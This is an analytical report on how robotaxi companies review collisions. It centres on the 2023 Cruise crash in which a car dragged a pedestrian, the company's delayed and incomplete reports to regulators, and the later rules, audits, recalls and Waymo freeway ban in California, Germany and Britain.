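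Strict limits can also keep the footage from people who need it. If only two people can open a recording and both are asleep, the review has to wait until morning. A better arrangement would give everyone on the collision team access as soon as a case opens, and log each file they view and how much of it they play. The log would protect privacy by discouraging idle viewing, and would let a manager check that someone had watched the recording to the end.

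## The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023, hour by hour

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Remote agents in Arizona were connected to the car within seconds. The earliest message that investigators found describing the dragging was written more than six hours later.

This is the best-documented failure of collision review. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the firm's lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Cruise published both reports in one filing, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out.

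### Nine seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 pm the empty Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light at Market Street. When the light changed, both drove across the junction. On the far side, a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic in front of her. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled.

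Exponent timed what followed from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The ADS starts to brake from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
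| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The ADS registers a wheel fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by sending the brake command the instant she landed. A reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the same figures to argue that the car had time to stop but braked half a second too late. He also points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking through its lane, because its software predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Both can be right, because Exponent compared the car with a human driver and Koopman compared it with what a computer should manage.

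The second movement is much harder to defend. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's collision software worked out where something had hit the car from where the ADS had been tracking objects just before the impact. The tracking had become unreliable soon after the Nissan hit the woman. The ADS last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact, and after that registered only that something occupied the road ahead. The car's bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

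The software rated the side collision as less severe, so the car was to stop in the outermost lane. After a severe frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop on the spot.

When choosing its response to a collision, the software treated everything smaller than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so recognising her as a person would not have helped. The problem was that it had the wrong position for her.

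A second error then caused the car to move. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the ADS looked for another place to stop. In its public statement, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor but not a leading cause. But according to Exponent, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still that night. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable and that a car must behave safely after a collision despite them. That seems right, since correcting one mislabelled lane edge doesn't prevent other map errors.

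A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The ADS briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds the traction control system came on because her body was resisting the car's movement.

The car eventually stopped because of what its software treated as an unrelated fault. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and once the difference had built up, the ADS ended the trip. Otherwise the car could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet, or a full block. Exponent calls the response to the fault an immediate stop, but it took three seconds. Koopman notes that Cruise had designed this response to slow the car gradually.

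### Whether a person could have prevented the drag

The drag covered 20 feet and lasted seven seconds, an average of about 2 mph. At the car's top speed of 7.7 mph, it would have lasted 1.8 seconds, too short for anyone to react. A remote agent had more time than that, but probably still not enough.

Koopman concludes from the two reports that the remote centre connected within five seconds of contact, while the car was still moving. Exponent cites 1.5 seconds as enough for most drivers to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead. If an agent's screen had opened at exactly five seconds and the agent had taken 1.5 seconds to respond, the agent would have sent a stop command at 6.5 seconds, 0.7 seconds after the car began to stop by itself. At most, a command to brake harder might have shortened the last two seconds of the drag.

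An agent who connected at two seconds and took 1.5 seconds to react could have sent the command at 3.5 seconds, early enough to spare the woman much of the drag. Even someone watching live before the crash could hardly have prevented the drag altogether. The car moved off 1.83 seconds after contact, so the same reaction time would have left a third of a second for the command to reach the car and take effect. Exponent puts the reaction time for unexpected hazards at night at two to three seconds, and by then the car would already have been moving.

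So an agent could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited before moving. Koopman recommends a short wait for an agent after any collision. He suspects that public anger over stalled robotaxis blocking streets discouraged designers from making the cars wait. He also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one in the car would have noticed the woman and intervened.

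Cruise gave conflicting accounts of when the remote agents connected. Early the next morning, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, described the first remote session as showing the car beside the Nissan and then driving forward. Less than three hours later, at 6:25, the chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote to colleagues that the car had moved one or two lengths before the remote connection. On 16 October Cruise told regulators that agents were connected when the car moved, but that the car moved on its own and the agents gave input only after its final stop.

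These accounts are consistent if the session's data included video from before an agent joined, because Wood could then have seen a movement that nobody had watched live. But two agents' recollections suggest that at least some of the movement was visible or audible at the time. A Cruise employee interviewed remote staff on 10 and 12 October, and the notes record one agent saying that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The other said that the woman was flung onto the car's bonnet and that "you could see and hear the bumps".

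The detail about the bonnet is doubtful. Exponent found that the Nissan carried her on its bonnet and that she was face down on the road before the Cruise car reached her. Koopman accepts the agent's version, but the agent was speaking more than a week later and may have mixed up the live session with a clip that showed the Nissan. The bumps are better evidence because that clip had no sound. If the agent did hear them, it was probably through the live connection or the earlier, shorter clip.

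Neither agent spoke to Quinn Emanuel. The lawyers learned of them only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December, when one declined an interview and the other did not reply. A third agent who was on shift that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked them about the crash (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*).

### What staff had, and when they had it

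The times below come from the inquiry and Koopman's merged timeline. Sev-0 was Cruise's top severity grade, for crashes with a moderate or worse injury, and Sev-1 was for minor collisions.

| Time | Evidence | Who had it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | Live session, and a three-second clip with sound | Remote agents in Arizona | There had been a collision; one agent noticed the pullover |
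| 9:32 pm | 14-second clip without sound, ending before the drag | Remote agents, then the incident response team | The Nissan had hit her first |
| 9:37 pm | Emergency crews talking through the car's speakers | A remote agent | The car had to stay where it was |
| 9:49 pm | The clip, and whatever the agents had passed on | Incident response team | Sev-1 |
| From 10:17 pm | Blood and skin two to three car lengths from the car; over 100 photographs and videos | Contractors at the scene | At least one had some idea that the car had dragged her |
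| 11:31 pm | No new footage from the car | Incident response team, which then paged up to 200 more people | Sev-0 |
| 12:15 am | The 14-second clip | Executives and other staff, in a meeting with over 140 invitees | The press needed to hear about the Nissan |
| 2:14 am | Full 45-second video, including the drag | Nobody, because the system sent no notice | Nothing |
| 2:23 am | Scene photographs, now in the incident database | Staff who opened the database from 5:11 am | Unknown |
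| 3:45 am | Data from the remote session | Wood, then the 77 people in the chat channel | The car had driven on with her underneath |
| 6:28 am | Full video, posted in the channel | Everyone in the channel | The drag was visible |
| 12:05 pm | Engineers' chart of the car's movements | The crisis team, then senior leaders | The car had dragged her about 20 feet |

Koopman says the first clip showed only the collision. If it covered the three seconds after contact, as the inquiry's list of videos indicates, its last 1.2 seconds would have shown the car starting to move again. An agent could easily miss that in a small, low-resolution picture, especially in a clip too short to show where the car ended up.

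The 14-second clip was more misleading because it looked complete. It had nine camera views and clearly showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the Cruise car. Staff relied on it for most of the night.

There is no sign that anyone at Cruise called 911. A bystander's call alerted dispatchers at 9:31, and Koopman thinks the company was lucky that someone called. By his account, the agents knew immediately that a pedestrian was hurt, so they had good reason to call.

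### The evidence that waited

Four kinds of evidence could have told the response team about the drag.

| Evidence | When it existed | When someone used or could have used it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote session data | 9:29 pm | 3:45 am | 6 hours 16 minutes |
| The agents' own accounts | 9:29 pm | 10 October at the earliest | Over a week |
| Scene photographs | From 10:17 pm | 5:11 am at the earliest | Up to 6 hours 54 minutes |
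| Full video | 2:14 am | 6:28 am | 4 hours 14 minutes |

The full video was delayed at first because the car had to stay at the scene until the police released it. Officers agreed not to impound it after Cruise gave them a copy of the 14-second clip, and the car reached the depot at 1:30 am. The system automatically prioritized the collision recording and had it ready 44 minutes later, but didn't notify staff until 6:28 am, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

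People who watched the video could hardly miss the car setting off again. One employee, who first saw the video that afternoon, compared that moment to a "jolt of lightning".

A prompt notice would still have come too late for the press statement, which Cruise issued at 12:53 am, 81 minutes before the full video existed. It would have arrived only an hour and a half before Wood's message. To correct the company's account before it went public, staff needed to open the session data or ask the agents or contractors.

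The photographs took longer to arrive because Cruise told the contractor to bring the phone to its offices instead of uploading them to a chat channel, as contractors normally did. The contractor took this to be a way of protecting the woman's privacy. That was a decent reason to keep pictures of her injuries out of a busy channel, but the contractor could have phoned someone to describe the trail of blood instead of reporting nothing for four hours.

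Some of the evidence was public and could be checked without special software or access to the car. In a message at 6:56 am, an engineer pointed out that anyone could compare Cruise's video of the moments before the impact with a social media video of the car at rest, and use markings at the scene to see that the car had moved about seven metres.

### Why it took six hours

Staff first went wrong by assuming that the partial clip showed the whole collision. In it, they saw the woman land in front of the car and the car hit her. At 12:16 am the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. The clip could not support that, because it ended before the car's final stop.

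Partial footage does not explain why the response team first graded the crash as minor, because Cruise's remote agent had already been talking to the rescuers. At 9:37 emergency crews were on the scene, and they told the agent several times to keep the car parked and power it down. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the woman from under the car at about 9:40. The response team graded the crash nine minutes later.

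Koopman calls the low grade unexplained. The inquiry's report says remote assistance had characterised the crash as a "minor collision", and that the car pulled over as a result. This can't be quite right, because the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any person could have labelled the crash. Notes from the meeting where Wood gave this explanation read "Detected as a minor collision", which sounds like the car's own classification. If that label then reached the response team, the sensing error that made the car pull over may also have led staff to grade the crash too low, but the published documents don't show whether this happened.

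The low grade explains only part of the delay. The crash stayed at Sev-1 for an hour and 42 minutes, with about 20 people in the virtual "war room", Cruise's name for its online meeting and chat channel. It was then at Sev-0 for over four more hours before Wood's message. Far more people were involved at that stage, but paging them did not bring the session data to anyone's attention.

Many of the staff were examining the footage to see who hit the woman first, and the 14-second clip was enough for that. The first news reports left out the Nissan and blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash, and a statement from the fire department didn't mention the Nissan either. Executives felt "under siege". Their complaint about the coverage was fair, but the inquiry found that correcting the press soon took up almost all of the war room's attention. Shortly after 1 am the chief executive, Kyle Vogt,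 cut a four-second clip showing only the Nissan's impact, and a colleague asked Wood for another short version.

At 6:25 am, West told senior leaders that the Cruise car had moved after the collision. Vogt still focused on the Nissan in his reply and suggested simulating what a Cruise car would have done in its place.

Cruise also had a playbook for Sev-0 crashes, which set out people's roles and the phases of the response, from mobilising staff and securing the scene to assessing the problem and recovering. At least one employee told the inquiry that staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive", and the lawyers found other signs that this was true. It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because the published description does not say whether the playbook told anyone to question the agents or check the session data. If it didn't, following it would not have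 revealed the drag.

The lack of a named reviewer best explains the length of the delay. Wood, who lives in the Eastern time zone, replied to the request for a short video at 3:01 am San Francisco time, saying that he was just waking up. He sent it 20 minutes later, and 24 minutes after that he posted his finding about the drag. One employee with access to the data had found in under 45 minutes, while also doing another job, what staff in the war room had missed all night. The inquiry found nobody else at Cruise who had opened that data by then. Koopman adds that the remote agents were contractors, so a statement about Cruise employees does not cover them.

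Wood may not have been the first to mention the dragging. Two people told the inquiry that they remembered a discussion of it in the online meeting, and one said this was before 4 am. Neither could identify who was speaking. If that person was right about the time, someone in the meeting may have known before 3:45, in which case staff failed to pass the information on as well as to find it.

After Wood's message, more than 100 people joined a crisis call at 6 am. At 6:17 an engineer who had joined late privately asked Wood whether anyone had mentioned that the car moved after the collision. Wood replied that nobody had yet and that he would. Cruise did not raise the dragging in any of its meetings with regulators and other officials later that day.

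### How far to trust the inquiry

Cruise and General Motors were Quinn Emanuel's clients. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own. The lawyers did not interview any regulators. They also could not interview four other contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused to talk after losing their jobs.

The lawyers' assignment did not include safety. Koopman's first reaction, in *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* (2024), was that remarkably little of the material dealt with safety. In a later paper, he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data was complete.

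These problems affect the timeline least. Most of it rests on timestamps from messages and video files, and much of it embarrasses the company that paid for it. What the agents saw and heard is far less certain. The lawyers had only a colleague's notes of what two agents said, and they judged some of the other recollections "contrary to the weight of the evidence".

### Grounding the fleet, and the recall

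At 12:40 pm on 3 October, engineers and safety staff showed senior leaders their chart of the car's movements. They also asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a quick software fix to help the cars detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area immediately around them. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning a very rare combination of events. Cruise closed the war room that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash. Some employees proposed a smaller follow-up group, but it never met.

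The engineers were worried that a car could fail to detect a person underneath it and then drive on. It is rare for a woman hit by another car to land in front of a robotaxi, but someone who tripped and fell in front of the car might have been in the same danger. The fault was in the software, so Cruise's other cars had it too.

Cruise described the defect in much the same way on 2 November, when it filed a recall covering 950 of its automated driving systems. It said in the recall notice that after some collisions the cars might try to pull over when they should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise had written an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and it promised to install the update before any car drove again without a person on board.

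Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until there is no doubt about where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who might be underneath the car. Neither the ADS nor the agents could have met this stricter condition in the 1.83 seconds before the car moved off.

Cruise's driverless service had already stopped by the time of the recall. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days Cruise paused the service everywhere else, three weeks after its engineers had asked about grounding the fleet.

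## Telling regulators, and checking the companies' reviews

Regulators depend largely on what a company tells them about a collision, because the company holds the recordings. If staff misread the collision, the report will probably repeat their mistake. Staff can also understand a collision correctly but leave the worst part out of the report. Within a day of the October 2023 crash, Cruise's engineers had charted how its car dragged a pedestrian, but the company's first reports did not mention the dragging.

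### What companies must report, and when

NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, gives companies five days to report a serious crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Lesser crashes with more than $1,000 of damage go into a monthly report.

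The five-day reporting period starts when the company has notice of the crash, and an unverified complaint or a news story counts as notice. This is why Waymo has reported crashes it was not sure had happened. If the car does not detect an impact and nobody complains, the period never starts.

The California DMV requires a copy of the full federal report by the same deadlines. The June 2025 terms will continue to apply in California even if NHTSA rescinds its order. The California Public Utilities Commission separately licenses paid rides, under decisions that build on the DMV's permits, as it explains in a letter approving a Waymo request (CPUC, 2026).

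| What happened | Who must hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | NHTSA, and the DMV if it was in California | 5 days after notice |
| Lesser crash with over $1,000 of damage | The same | 15th of the next month |
| Important new facts about a reported crash | NHTSA | 15th of the next month |
| Police notice of a traffic violation | California DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |
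| Safety defect | NHTSA, with a copy to the California DMV | The DMV's copy is due the day the company files with NHTSA |

The deadline for corrections is the weakest. A company that learns on 1 October that its report was wrong has until 15 November to correct it. That is reasonable for a revised repair estimate, but much too slow if the report left out how someone was hurt.

### A report that was on time and wrong

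In 2023 companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report after ten days. Cruise met the first deadline with a report on 3 October that described the impact with the woman but left out the dragging. The ten-day update also omitted the dragging.

Cruise's staff also spoke to officials on 3 October, including some from NHTSA and the DMV. According to Quinn Emanuel's inquiry, more than 100 employees already knew that the car had moved again after the impact. Staff planned to play the full 45-second video and rely on it to show what had happened. The internet connection kept failing, so the officials probably did not see all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

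The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise disputed this, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had at least tried to play the whole video. But the officials did not learn of the dragging from the video, and staff could have told them about it in one sentence.

Cruise gave the utilities commission even less information. It told the commission's staff about the crash by phone without mentioning the dragging, and sent the full video on 19 October.

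The longer deadline now in force gives honest staff time to recover the full recording before they file, but it would not have fixed Cruise's reports, because the company had the evidence within a day. Regulators could guard against such omissions by asking direct questions on the form, such as whether the car moved after first contact and how far. A company would then have to give a false answer to hide a fact that it could otherwise leave out of a written summary and later call an oversight.

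### The suspension and the fines

| Authority | Date | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty | Withholding the full facts and video for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
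| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | A false report to a federal investigation |

The commission's penalty comes to $7,500 a day. Cruise first offered $75,000, but an administrative law judge asked for more. NHTSA's settlement also required a plan for better reporting and regular meetings with the agency for at least two years.

In its clearest admission, Cruise told federal prosecutors in San Francisco that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or staff meant to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. The admission is stronger evidence of what the company did, because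 Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel and had no reason to admit more to prosecutors than it had to, but it doesn't show which individuals intended to mislead anyone.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had received billions from General Motors. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. In a recent paper, the California State Assembly still listed Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

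Under California's current rules, the DMV can immediately suspend a company that misrepresents safety information. For other incorrect or misleading submissions, it must give 30 days' notice.

### California's rules for remote staff

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules set much stricter qualifications for people who drive a car remotely than for people who advise it.

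A remote driver needs a permit from the DMV and must have held a driving licence for the previous three years. The rules exclude anyone who caused an injury crash in that time or was convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. The company must also explain how it prevents fatigue.

Someone who gives only remote assistance needs a valid licence, along with training and certification for each type of request. California DMV requires companies to record where each licence was issued but does not require an American one, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines appear to qualify. The licence requirement could exclude a few of Motional's agents, who the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. Such a disability probably would not make them worse at recognising a person on a screen.

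An agent in Michigan who was only giving advice sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. Advice can be dangerous too, which weakens the case for having different rules for advice and driving. Tests using recordings of real collisions would probably measure agents' ability better than their driving records do.

Companies must also certify that each car has a communication link with a backup network, and that they continuously monitor the link and the car's status. Software can do this monitoring by checking that the car is online and working, so a person does not have to watch the car. In robotaxis, passengers must be able to talk to staff if something goes wrong.

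The rules set several time limits for staff, but none for reviewing an impact alert:

| What starts the clock | Time allowed in California |
|---|---|
| A police officer or firefighter phones the company | 30 seconds to answer |
| An officer near the car uses its voice link | 30 seconds to reach staff |
| Emergency officials tell the company to keep cars out of an area | 2 minutes to instruct the fleet |
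| The ADS sends an impact alert | No limit |

A firefighter at the scene is therefore entitled to a quick answer, while an injured pedestrian depends on how quickly the company chooses to review the alert. Even the 30-second limit may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the rules require the person who answers to have "situational awareness" of the car but do not define the term. An agent could answer in ten seconds and then spend two minutes finding out which car the caller means.

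A deadline for opening alerts would still be useful, but Cruise would have met it. Its remote centre connected to the car within seconds, yet more than six hours passed before anyone wrote that the car had dragged the woman. A second deadline, for someone to question the agents and watch the recording to the end, would address that delay better.

California requires companies applying for a permit to describe their own arrangements, rather than setting such deadlines for them. They must state how quickly agents respond, what data agents receive, and the average and longest delays on the connection. They must also explain how they respond to incidents, rehearse that response and investigate afterwards. The DMV can therefore learn much of what outsiders can't, and companies can black out confidential parts of the public copy. Waymo already had a permit when the rules changed, and deployment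 permits do not expire, so it may not have to submit all of this until it asks to change its service.

### Germany and Britain

Germany requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving system and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, the supervisor must respond when the vehicle signals a problem, and must contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. The Act does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously.

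Of these rules, the duty to contact passengers comes closest to setting a deadline for collision review. A robotaxi that pulls over after hitting someone would normally trigger it, but the law specifies no number of seconds. The duty covers only people inside the vehicle, so it would not have directly helped the woman under Cruise's empty car. The supervisor must separately take any steps needed to keep traffic safe, which could include keeping the vehicle still.

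A German ordinance of 2022 required supervisors to have, among other qualifications, a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. An engineer may be better at diagnosing a failed sensor, but there is little reason to think an engineer would be better at noticing that a pedestrian has disappeared from the picture. Requiring engineers could also leave a company with fewer people to answer alerts.

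Britain puts the main duty on the company. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that drives without anyone responsible on board needs a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems during the journey. This duty seems to cover both missed impacts and slow responses to alerts. The Act sets no time limit for reviewing an alert and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. When the Act passed in May 2024, the government expected self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2026. It later set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full system.

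The British law does more to encourage candour. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information it must provide, and senior managers can be liable too. The law also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Staff may speak more freely to these inspectors than to their employer's lawyers.

### What an audit can find

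TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, comparing it with the industry's 2023 guidance. The audit is the main outside check on the programme that Waymo itself arranged, and Waymo presents it as independent confirmation that the programme follows the guidance.

The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has sensible procedures and trains people to use them, but much weaker evidence that staff judge collisions correctly. It used the 2023 document, not the industry's separate 2025 guidance on what a car should do immediately after a crash. A company can also pass an audit of its procedures and still make mistakes in individual cases, as when the agent in Austin gave the wrong answer in January 2026, after the audit.

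An auditor could measure the accuracy of the staff's first judgements directly by comparing them with the full recordings of a random sample of collisions. If the auditor found no serious misjudgements in a sample of 300, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. Waymo has enough collisions for a sample of that size. Its vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes on California's public dashboard for 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

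The sample would have to include alerts that staff dismissed as false, because a missed injury would be among them. It would still leave out impacts that the car never detected, so the auditor would also have to search ordinary recordings.

### What federal investigators add

Federal investigators can demand evidence that a company would not publish. The National Transportation Safety Board revealed the question that the Waymo car in Austin had sent and the answer it received. The crash reporting rules would not have revealed this exchange, because the car did not hit anything. NHTSA's questions to Waymo about the Santa Monica collision also covered much more than a standard crash report does.

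The safety board looks for causes and makes recommendations, but cannot order a company to do anything. NHTSA can press for a recall and fine companies that break its reporting rules.

Both are slow compared with how quickly companies change their software. The safety board often takes more than a year to publish its final findings, and by then the cars may be running a different version. The delay matters less for evidence about staff, because screens and procedures probably change more slowly than driving software, and a lesson about checking under the car will still apply. A bigger limitation is that investigators choose a few striking cases, which can show that an agent made a mistake but not how often agents make them.

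Recalls also reveal problems that don't show up in crash counts. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 19 November 2026 Waymo filed a recall concerning junctions where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had already finished updating its cars on 6 November. The published account does not mention whether the car asked a remote agent for help.

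### What the companies keep to themselves

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. His office argues that the public needs the number to judge how autonomous the cars are. It is most concerned about Tesla, because Tesla's agents can drive the cars.

The companies treat the figure as confidential business information. They also say that their agents advise the car while the automated driving system stays in control. Waymo also argues that its cars usually settle the question before the agent replies. If so, a raw count of requests would make the cars look more dependent on people than they are, and would penalise a company for designing its cars to ask when in doubt.

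California has accepted a similar argument about test drivers. Companies used to have to report every time a test driver switched off the automated driving system, including precautionary and routine cases. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped this requirement because the numbers gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report cases where a test driver took over because the system had failed.

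That is a good reason to ask for better numbers, but companies should still publish some. They could disclose how often agents' answers later prove wrong, how long staff take to open an impact alert, and how many collisions they learn about from someone other than the car. Competitors would learn little from these figures about how the software works. The number of collisions reported by someone other than the car would be especially useful, because nobody outside the companies can currently estimate how many impacts the cars fail to detect.

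Waymo often answers criticism by pointing to its safety record. The company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars. The Assembly paper describes Waymo as the only self-driving company in California with a deployment permit, so its large share of the state's crashes is not evidence against it.

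This record is strong evidence that the cars crash less, but it shows little about what staff do after a crash. A collision in which a car drags someone counts as one serious crash whether staff notice in ten seconds or six hours. The record also comes largely from crashes that companies reported. Impacts that staff miss are unlikely to change the figures for serious crashes much, because somebody usually calls an ambulance, but they could change the figures for minor injuries more.

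### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

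The department acted because Waymo's cars kept driving into active construction zones. On 5 November three of them entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June over closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

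The department did not mention remote staff in its stated reasons for the ban. Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so staff probably had no impact alert to review. The ban is therefore not evidence that Waymo reviews collisions badly.

Neither Groveman nor Waymo explained whether the cars requested remote assistance before entering the closure. If they did, an agent may have given a wrong answer, as in Austin. If they didn't, the software failed to detect that help was needed, and a better agent would have made no difference. Three cars made the same mistake, which makes a software fault more likely, though one agent could also have misread the same closure three times.

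The case also shows that the DMV can now act quickly. It imposed the ban six days after the cars entered the closure, whereas it took 22 days to suspend Cruise after a serious injury. The rules allow an immediate restriction when severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation can finish, so the department could act before a car hit a construction worker. It could also limit the ban to the roads where it saw the danger.

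Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets and gave no date for resuming, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The California ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, covering closed freeway lanes, and was still working on the fix the next day. The DMV can also immediately suspend any vehicles under an open recall of their automated driving system, which gives Waymo another reason to finish the fix.
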